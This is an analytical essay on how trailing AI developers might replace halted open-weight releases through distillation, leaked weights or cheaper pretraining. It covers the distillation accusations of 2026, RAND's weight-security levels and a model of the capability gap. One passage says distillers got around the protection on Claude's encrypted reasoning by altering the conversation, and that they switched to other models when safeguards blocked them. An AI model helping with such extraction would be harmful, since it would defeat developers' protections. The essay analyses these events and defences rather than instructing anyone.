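Researchers call the stronger model the *teacher* and the model in training the *student*. The developer gathers requests that resemble the work it wants the student to do, sends them to the teacher and discards the bad answers. It can check a maths answer against the known result and run a program to see whether it works, but for an essay it may have to use another model to grade it. It then fine-tunes the student on the remaining answers, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

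A written answer contains only part of what the teacher computed. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and then picks one. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 7% and "banana" almost 0%. The answer shows only "Canberra". A student trained on the full probabilities also learns that "Sydney" is a more plausible mistake than "banana", so it learns more from each example. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean made this argument in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which popularised the method.

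Closed developers mostly withhold the full set of probabilities their models assign to possible next tokens. Customers get text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Google trained its small Gemma 2 models on a larger model's full probabilities in 2024, but it owned both models. Anyone with a model's weights can also compute them. If open releases stopped, outsiders would therefore also stop getting new models whose full probabilities they could use for distillation, which carry more information than text alone.

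In principle, a developer could buy enough text from a closed model to pretrain a student model from scratch. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, buying as many tokens as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 (14.8 trillion) would cost $148 million, about 27 times what DeepSeek says it spent on training the model. Developers therefore mostly get a base model some other way and use the closed model's answers for post-training.

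### What can a student learn?

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning models to imitate ChatGPT closed little or none of the gap between them and ChatGPT on tests of knowledge and coding. Early imitations such as Alpaca and Vicuna had seemed to show that a model could learn nearly everything this way for a few hundred dollars. The study fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which the raters mistook for ability.

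A larger base model helped, but more data of the same general kind barely did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of looking for shortcuts. But they also found that imitation worked for a narrow skill if the examples covered it well, and later developers got much further with this approach.

In January 2025, DeepSeek had its reasoning model R1 write out its working on a large set of problems. It kept about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning tasks, and used them to fine-tune six Qwen and Llama models without any reinforcement learning. The table gives scores reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on the 2024 AIME for maths and GPQA Diamond for science.

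| Student | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| R1 itself, 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |

All six student models trained on the same examples, so the differences in their scores come from the models themselves. The smallest Qwen model got less than half of R1's maths score, while the 32-billion-parameter one came within about seven points of it. Size isn't the only factor, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored higher in maths, though lower in science, than a Llama model more than twice its size.

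DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone. After more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47.0 on the same AIME, about 26 points below the distilled version. For a small model, distillation from a strong model therefore worked much better than long reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek thought that surpassing the best existing models would probably take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

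A student model may need far fewer than 800,000 examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues started with 59,000 questions and picked 1,000 that were hard, varied and free of obvious errors. They collected a Google Gemini model's reasoning on each question and used it to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips. Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and reached 56.7% when the researchers also made the model keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped.

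The AIME has only 30 questions, so a score of 50.0 means 15 correct answers instead of 8. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 16, while 1,000 examples picked at random gave 11. These differences are small enough that luck could explain some of them. Qwen also improved by about ten points on GPQA Diamond, so a few lucky answers don't explain the whole gain.

A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so Qwen must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length. If so, the method should fail on a student model that lacks that knowledge. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. Models with up to about 3 billion parameters didn't consistently benefit from a strong teacher's long reasoning, and often learned more from shorter explanations or a weaker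 teacher.

These experiments are encouraging for people who already have a strong open model, since today's open models learn much better from distillation than the Qwen models of 2024 did. They are less useful as a guide to how much today's models would gain. Kimi K3.1 Pro and its rivals have already had far more training in long reasoning than the Qwen models in the s1 and R1 experiments, so a thousand more examples of it would probably change little.

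### The accusations of 2026

American companies say that Chinese developers have been distilling their models for years, on a far larger scale than these experiments. In a February memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, according to Liu (2026) in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these and DeepSeek for only 150,000.

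By autumn the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, blamed seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five. The counts cover different periods, so the last column of the table gives the average per day.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, more than | Average per day, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
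| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Claude isn't sold in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. Anthropic says that one of the other two companies, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that the other, MiniMax, set up a reselling business through a shell company, probably to collect such records itself.

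The largest figure, 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July, is surprisingly high given an earlier count. In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reports. To reach the larger total, Alibaba would have needed to average at least 2.2 million a day after 5 June, more than three times its earlier rate. That is possible, since Anthropic says the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic may also have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after June.

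A count of exchanges doesn't measure how much Claude's own answers contributed to the finished models, because not every exchange becomes a training example. Z.ai used most of its traffic to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and used the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic objects to all of these uses.

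One allegation is that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept some of those answers for training. If this is true, some people who thought they were testing Kimi on Moonshot's service were actually testing Claude. Anyone who tests the downloaded weights on their own machines avoids this problem.

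The US government has backed the companies. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of those companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported.

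### How the accused replied

Most of the companies said little in public. DeepSeek hadn't commented on OpenAI's claims when Liu wrote in February, Alibaba didn't answer questions from Global Times in June, and Z.ai didn't immediately answer Reuters in October. The Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, who said the accusations came from anxiety about losing technological dominance and that the whole industry uses distillation. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

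American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to make Kimi K3 and threatened sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), in which a spokesperson said the claims "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal basis. The ministry also called them a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

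That last point is partly right. Thinking Machines, for instance, began Inkling's post-training with examples written by Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids using Claude to train competing models and doesn't sell it in China. The ministry's comparison is a good reply to anyone who says distillation is wrong in itself, but Anthropic doesn't say that, and the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts distillation when the teacher model's owner has authorised it.

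The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This defence is weak because fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is quick. The s1 team fine-tuned its model in under half an hour, although a leading developer would train a much larger model on far more data. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

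### What can outsiders check?

Nobody outside these companies can check the central evidence. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same users. It has not published the records, and doing so would expose customers and show distillers how it caught them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported limits on selling them chips, so it gains if people believe those companies' progress depends on Claude.

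Still, Chinese developers probably did collect answers from American models on a large scale. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three US agencies all say so, and the ministry's claim that everybody distils doesn't fit well with its claim that Chinese companies don't. The American companies also haven't always accused everyone they could. In July, OpenAI's president said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). OpenAI made the accusation only on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

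It is much harder to say how much the answers helped. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert describes the benefits as "very jagged". A developer with no training method of its own for a skill can get a huge improvement from a small amount of the best model's data. But he considers most distillation more mundane, with developers using a model to process and refine data they already have, which several models could do. This seems to conflict with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of what these companies do.

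Published weights don't settle the question, because they don't show what a developer trained them on. The best evidence would be a comparison of two copies of the same base model, one trained with Claude's answers and one without, but only the developers could make it. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but its September report gives no scores.

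Tests of Kimi K3 provide indirect evidence. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking tests that British and American government researchers ran in July. One set of 41 tasks involved flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi failed to run code of its own choosing in all 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

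The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this gap in hacking ability. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of advanced hacking. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, so they saw skills that distillers could not have copied. The explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may have worked less on hacking, or removed some of the ability on purpose, as it reportedly did before a later launch.

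If The Decoder is right, a distilled model may score about as well as its teacher on common tests but be far less capable at tasks the teacher refuses to do. This would most affect trailing actors who want a model to defend their own networks.

### How closed developers defend themselves

Distillers usually gain the most from the teacher's *reasoning*, the working a model writes before its answer. s1 and the R1 students learned from the full reasoning. Claude now gives users a summary, and Anthropic encrypts the original. Software still has to send the encrypted reasoning back with each new message so that Claude can continue where it left off, and distillers found that they could make Claude write the reasoning out by altering the rest of the conversation.

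Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a countermeasure in which the company's API now checks that encrypted reasoning comes back with exactly the conversation that produced it, and returns an error if it doesn't. The rule applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. Developers whose software shortens old messages to save money have had to rewrite that software or do without the earlier reasoning.

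Anthropic also looks for groups of accounts that behave alike and tries to identify the company behind them so it can ban them together. It can ask users it suspects to prove their identity. Automatic filters block requests that seem designed to extract reasoning, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some of the blocked requests, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

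Anthropic announced on 12 October that these measures had cut the amount of data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%, and that the filter blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Clubic notes that these figures come from Anthropic's internal tests and that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold. The figures also exclude any distillers Anthropic hasn't noticed.

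Even if the figures are right, the remaining data could be enough for useful distillation. A 99% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used for its six student models. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's figure concerns reasoning rather than exchanges, and improving a leading model takes harder examples than it did in early 2025. Distillers can also still use Claude's final answers, or have it grade their own model's work, without seeing its hidden reasoning.

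A good defence may only send distillers to another company's model. Anthropic says Z.ai first tried to distill hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to another American company's best model. A US government assessment found that GLM-5.3, the model Z.ai was preparing, was the most capable open model at hacking, according to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. To stop a determined distiller, closed developers would all have to defend their models about equally well or keep their best ones off the market. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the general public can't use.

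### Contracts and sanctions

Most leading closed developers also ban distillation in their terms of service. These terms matter because copyright probably wouldn't help the developers much. The US Copyright Office considers text written entirely by a machine ineligible for copyright, and the developers' terms generally let customers own the answers they receive. A developer can close an account or sue for breach of contract, but it would have trouble enforcing a judgment against a company in China that used a reseller.

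The terms therefore restrict American and European companies more than the companies Anthropic is complaining about. A start-up in California that trained its model on Claude's answers could lose access to Claude and be sued. Distilling from an open model whose licence allows it, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, would be safer, but after a halt those models would get older too.

Sanctions are the main legal proposal against the Chinese developers. Nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to the Chinese ministry's statement. They had reason to worry, because sanctions that made it illegal to use Moonshot's models would affect law-abiding American companies much as an end to Moonshot's releases would. Existing weights would still work, but companies might no longer be allowed to run them.

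### Who benefits if nobody publishes?

Most trailing actors who have benefited from distillation did not do the distilling themselves. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models and released them for anyone to download. If Anthropic is right that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen3.5, people who built on the open Qwen3.5 models also got some of the benefit without querying Claude.

That chain depends on the distiller publishing the result. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had exhausted its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies host the model. If Moonshot had kept them, whatever it had learned from American models would have reached only the customers it had capacity to serve, and none of them could have retrained the model. Alibaba's customers are already in that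 position with Qwen4-Max, whether or not Alibaba used Claude's outputs to train it.

Some trailing actors could distill on a small scale. A company that processes insurance claims could buy a few thousand good answers and train an open model on them, if the teacher model's terms allowed it. But matching the largest alleged campaign, at 151 million exchanges, would cost about $7.5 million, assuming 5,000 tokens of new text per exchange and $10 per million tokens. The company would then have to train a very large model on those exchanges, and the best one it could download would be one published before the halt.

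## Could leaks keep new weights coming?

Distillation can only improve a model that somebody already has. A leak could supply a new one, and if it came from OpenAI or Anthropic, it might be better than any model whose weights a developer had published. But only two leaks of a capable language model's weights have been publicly confirmed since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, which most closed developers avoid.

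### Two leaks in four years

| Model | Date of leak | How it got out | How good it was at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA | March 2023 | Meta shared it with researchers, and someone posted it | Best open model, 11 to 14 months behind closed ones on MMLU |
| Mistral's miqu | January 2024 | A customer's employee posted it | About level with the best open model, behind GPT-4 |

RAND (2024), an American research institute, counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and cited these two. No third case seems to have become public by early December 2026.

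Miqu is the doubtful case, because it was never among the very best models. The Decoder reported that in most early tests Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 beat it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the model was old and the leaked copy was compressed. He also said Mistral had built it from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, so this leak depended on an earlier open release.

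The count leaves out NovelAI's image generator, which also leaked but isn't a language model, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos in April 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*), but people can use a model on its developer's servers without getting its weights.

Two leaks in four years is an average of one every two years, but a count this small is consistent with true rates from about one every 16 years to nearly two a year. Both leaks came in the first 14 months. If leaks had been equally likely throughout the four years, the chance of both coming that early would be about one in twelve, so the rate may well have fallen.

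Developers publish far more models than leak. Lambert and Brand count about 1,500 open language models over most of the same period, or roughly 750 deliberate releases for every leak. Many of those models are small, so counting only large ones is fairer, but developers published at least a dozen large models in 2026 alone. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists 15 notable releases on Hugging Face between 16 June and 14 July, though these include speech models and other kinds.

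Leaks at this rate would be a poor substitute for releases. Suppose all releases stopped, and every two years somebody leaked a model that was a year behind the best closed one, about as far behind as LLaMA was. The best available weights would be one year behind the best closed model after each leak and three years behind just before the next. If people leaked the best closed model each time, the lag would run from zero to two years, but neither known leak involved the best closed model of its day.

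### Why shared weights leak

Neither Meta nor Mistral treated its leaked weights as a secret it had to do everything possible to protect. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that Meta had been giving LLaMA to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and had planned to publish it anyway. Mistral had handed out miqu quite freely to early customers.

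The more people have a copy of the weights, the more potential leakers there are. A larger group also makes it harder to identify the leaker, as PromptRiskDB's *Model weight leak* points out, so each member has less reason to fear being caught.

Nevo illustrated how quickly the risk adds up using the example of a company that gives 50 employees full access to its weights. If each has a 98% chance of never leaking them, the chance of no leak is about 36% (0.98^50), so a leak is more likely than not.

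Nevo assumed 98% only for the sake of argument, and doubted that any chief executive could be that sure of 50 employees. But no employee has been publicly confirmed to have posted the weights of a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies may give full access to far fewer people, or their employees may be much less likely to leak, since they would risk their careers and possibly prison.

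Closed developers also avoid the kind of sharing that led to both known leaks. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI says it gives other companies access to its most capable models through an API so that the weights "remain controlled". If companies that now publish their models did the same, fewer outsiders would hold unpublished weights, and leaks would probably become rarer when trailing actors had the most use for them.

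A halt could also lead to more leaks if companies that stopped publishing their weights licensed them privately to banks or governments that wanted to run the models on their own machines. Weights shared this way have leaked before. Chinese developers would find it harder to do this abroad, because the draft export rules would require them to get an ordinary licence before giving a foreign customer unpublished weights.

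### Most thieves would keep the weights

A theft helps trailing actors as a group only if the thief publishes the weights. A government that steals a model to help its own companies or intelligence services has good reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would give rival countries the same model and alert the developer to the theft. Criminals could use a stolen model themselves, sell it or demand a ransom. Posting it for free would give up most of its value, though they might still do so if the developer refused to pay.

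The people behind the two known leaks don't seem to have wanted money. Somebody added the LLaMA link to Meta's page for the model, next to the application form, and suggested that it would save bandwidth. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* took this as a dig at the application process. Mensch blamed miqu's leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" and jokingly suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral. Anyone who posted the weights of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable could expect a much harsher response.

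Two is probably close to the true number of public leaks, because a leak that nobody notices doesn't help anyone. The number of secret thefts could be much higher. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of, on targets of all kinds, had never become public. If a government gave stolen weights to a company that published a derivative model, others would benefit too, but the company would risk exposing the theft.

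### How well do developers protect their weights?

Later work on weight security still uses the framework from RAND's 2024 study. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers each level should usually stop. The last column gives Nevo's rough description of what such an attacker might put into one operation.

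| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Several weeks of work, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Dozens of people, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by capable states | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million |
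| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Perhaps thousands of people and $1 billion |

RAND put disloyal employees and criminal gangs in one group because defending against either takes a similar investment. The employees may have much less money than a gang, but they start with far more access.

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also thought the weights could be secure only if a company cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

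SL3 matters most for the spread of capability, because employees are more likely than governments to publish what they take. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 security controls for reaching it. RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them within 6 to 12 months. This suggests that a large developer could protect its weights well against insiders, but it doesn't show that any developer has done so.

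Outsiders have little evidence of how secure any particular company is. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that companies' security levels were not public and that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common. RAND's benchmark for SL2 requires a company to keep weights only on servers, so a company that allowed them on laptops would not meet even the second level.

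If most developers reached SL3 but none reached SL5, trailing actors would get very little from leaks. Employees and criminal gangs would rarely be able to take the weights. The most capable states might still steal them, but would probably keep them to themselves.

Closed developers' ideas would be more likely to spread than their weights. A company can gather its weights in one place and guard them, as RAND noted in a separate report, while its research insights are scattered across code, documents and employees' heads. An engineer who changes jobs takes some of those insights along. Trailing actors would still need enough computing power to train a model using them.

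### What could people do with a leaked model?

People who downloaded a leaked model could run it and train it further, but they would have no licence to do so. A large hosting company or a bank would probably avoid the model, because the developer could sue and many customers would object. Trailing actors who can't run a large model themselves depend on large hosting companies, so many of them might never get to use the leaked one.

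Hosts don't always refuse leaked models. Miqu was still on Hugging Face when Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* appeared. But Mistral hardly seemed to want it removed, so the case is a poor guide to what a host would do if OpenAI or Anthropic demanded a takedown.

A leaked model may also come without the code for running it and the instructions for formatting requests that developers normally publish. Someone with only the weights might have to work out parts of the model's design, and Nevo said that isn't always possible from the weights alone. He thought this a small obstacle compared with training such a model, and a skilled team could probably overcome it. But nobody would fix the model's faults or publish a successor, and users couldn't be sure that an anonymous uploader hadn't altered the file.

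Hardware would be a bigger obstacle for most people. The memory needed to hold a model is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. For a model with one trillion parameters, this gives:

| Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Gaming cards with 24 GB each | Data-centre chips with 288 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (usual precision) | 2,000 GB | 84 | 7 |
| 1 (compressed) | 1,000 GB | 42 | 4 |
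| 0.5 (heavily compressed) | 500 GB | 21 | 2 |

A mixture-of-experts model needs as much memory for its weights as any other model of its size, because each new token may use different parameters.

These figures are minimums, because the computer also needs memory for the text it is processing. Amazon's minimum for Ergo is four to sixteen data-centre chips, depending on compression, which is about twice what this calculation gives for a model of that size.

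Further training takes much more memory. A common method that updates every parameter needs about 16 bytes for each one, or 16,000 gigabytes for this model. That would fill the memory of at least 56 of the data-centre chips. Methods such as LoRA, which leave the original weights unchanged, need far less, but the computer still has to hold the whole model.

LLaMA was useful to many people partly because it was small. At half a byte per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter version takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A hobbyist could perhaps run a leaked trillion-parameter model slowly on a pair of expensive Mac Studios, but a leaked model that size would mainly benefit organisations that own data-centre hardware, have engineers who can work without documentation, and don't mind the legal risk.

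## How large would the setback be, and for whom?

The size of the setback depends on the best option that remains. Leaks are rare, but this hardly matters if another company publishes a good AI model. A simple mathematical model can roughly estimate the setback, but it is only illustrative because its inputs are rounded and some are guesses.

### A simple model of the gap

After a stop, a trailing actor can use the best of four things:

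- the best open model from before the stop, plus whatever further training adds to it;
- the next releaser's model, if there is a next releaser;
- a leaked model, or an old one improved by distillation from a closed one;
- a model it pretrains itself.

The model calculates how many ECI points that option is behind the best closed model, assuming that closed models improve by 15 points a year. In Epoch AI's data, the best closed score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 13 points a year. Epoch's stricter estimate of the lag implies about 16 points a year.

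At 15 points of progress a year, a four-month lag puts open models 5 points behind, and the gap stays there if releases continue. If they stop and the next releaser is another four months behind, the gap grows for four months and then settles at 10 points, 5 of them due to the stop. If there is no other releaser and old models don't improve, the gap reaches 20 points after one year and 35 after two, with the stop accounting for 15 and 30 of those points.

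The starting gap of 5 points is probably too small, because the four-month figure comes from Epoch's more lenient test. Epoch measured a gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. A larger starting gap would make trailing actors worse off with or without a stop, so it wouldn't change the setback.

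A 15-point difference is easier to picture as a difference in the length of tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the ECI and compares its scores with *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. By the paper's formula, a model 15 points ahead can handle tasks roughly 11 times as long. If the better model could do a task that takes a person a day and a half of work, the other could do one that takes about an hour. The formula fitted models up to 2025 fairly well, but it may not hold for newer ones.

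### Which assumption matters most?

Each cell in the table gives the gap to the best closed model after one year and after two. The cells differ in how much the old open model improves with further training and how far behind the next releaser is. The table assumes that all the gains from further training come in the first year, because the cases of DeepSeek and Anysphere suggest that the easy improvements come early.

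| Gain from further training | Next releaser 4 months further back | 8 months | 12 months | No other releaser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 / 10 | 15 / 15 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 35 |
| 5 points | 10 / 10 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 20 | 15 / 30 |
| 10 points | 10 / 10 | 10 / 15 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 25 |

In the first year, further training of models already released can make up for the loss of a major developer's releases. If that training adds 10 points, the gap stays at 10 even if nobody else releases a model. By the second year, further training helps only if no other developer is releasing models. Over two years, the size of the setback depends most on whether there is another such developer, and then on how far behind its models are.

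A very good team could plausibly gain 5 to 10 points on the ECI. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1, and V3.2, which DeepSeek built on the same base about 11 months later, scored 146.5. That 13-point gain was slightly more than the rise in the best closed score over roughly the same period, but most of it came from reasoning training that today's models have already had. From R1-0528 in May 2025 to V3.2 in December, the gain was about 4 points in six months.

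Moonshot improved Kimi K2 by 5 points in four months, according to the same data. Epoch estimates that the improved model, K2 Thinking, took 40% more training compute than K2, so this was more than light fine-tuning. All these scores are uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6, for example, runs from 148 to 159, so even a 5-point setback might be hard to confirm for some time.

The gap between a leading open model and its substitute can change quickly. In April 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was one of the strongest American open models with an ECI score, and it was 11 points behind Kimi K2.6. At 15 points a year, that gap is about nine months of progress. In Raschka's December figures, Amazon's Ergo was less than three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two comparisons use different indexes, but Ergo's release alone probably removed much of the setback that a halt in Chinese releases would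 have caused in spring.

The table's estimates also depend on the substitute improving as fast as closed models. This may be too optimistic because, as Sequoia notes, Western developers also learn from Chinese open models. If the next releaser started four months further back and improved by 12 points a year instead of 15, the gap after two years would be about 16 points instead of 10.

Leaks and distillation change less. Distillation has the same effect as a larger gain from further training, so it moves an actor down the table by at most one row, unless it works much better than expected. A leaked model a year behind the closed frontier, as LLaMA roughly was, would be 15 points behind on the day it leaked. It would help a lot two years into a complete halt, but not at all if a substitute eight months further back were available.

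### How quickly does training get cheaper?

Trailing actors could eventually pretrain a good model themselves, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. Researchers agree that it falls quickly, but their estimates range from a factor of about 3 per year to a factor of 60.

Ho and colleagues estimate that, beyond the gains from added compute, the best models improve each year by as much as a sixfold increase in compute would achieve. To measure the effect of compute alone, they compared Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Capability on their scale rose by 0.168 each time compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The best models of each period gained about 0.297 a year more than their extra compute could explain, and a developer would need exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much compute, to get the same gain from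 compute alone. The estimate depends heavily on which Llama models are used. It is 4 times a year with Llama 2 and 20 with Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk organisation, estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. For each level, it fits a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median line gives a 16-fold fall each year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives a 60-fold fall. The author forecast a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

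A known weakness of this method is that each line rests on only a few models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that such lines have occasionally produced estimates as absurd as 30,000 times a year, and gives a best guess of 10 times a year. A commenter on the full version of the MIRI post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, thought 16 to 26 times was reasonable for the cost of reaching a benchmark score but overstated real catch-up progress.

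Hardware also gets cheaper. The computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). For gains from better algorithms, the paper uses an older estimate of a factor of 3 a year, which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023.

Suppose a company can afford a fiftieth of the compute used to train the best open model. If that model were DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the company's budget would be about $320,000 at the computing prices DeepSeek reported for V3, not counting staff or failed runs. The last column shows how long the company would have to wait before it could train an equally good model on the same budget, allowing for cheaper hardware.

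| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Range | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3 times | – | 34 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1–50 | 23 months |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10 times | 2–50 | 18 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | – | 15 months |
| MIRI, forecast | 20 times | 2–200 | 14 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | – | 11 months |

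At the end of the wait, the company would only have matched a model it could have downloaded for free at the start. Pretraining helps a trailing actor only once the result is better than the old open weights, which further training keeps improving. A company that could already afford a fifth of the compute would wait only about nine months at Ho and colleagues' rate. Such companies would be the most likely to start releasing open-weight models themselves.

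Small developers should probably plan with the lower estimates. Epoch's newsletter suggests that much of the measured progress comes from better data, including data written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute, but training it required the teacher. After a stop, the only newer teachers would be closed models. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so it is a better guide to what an actor could do alone.

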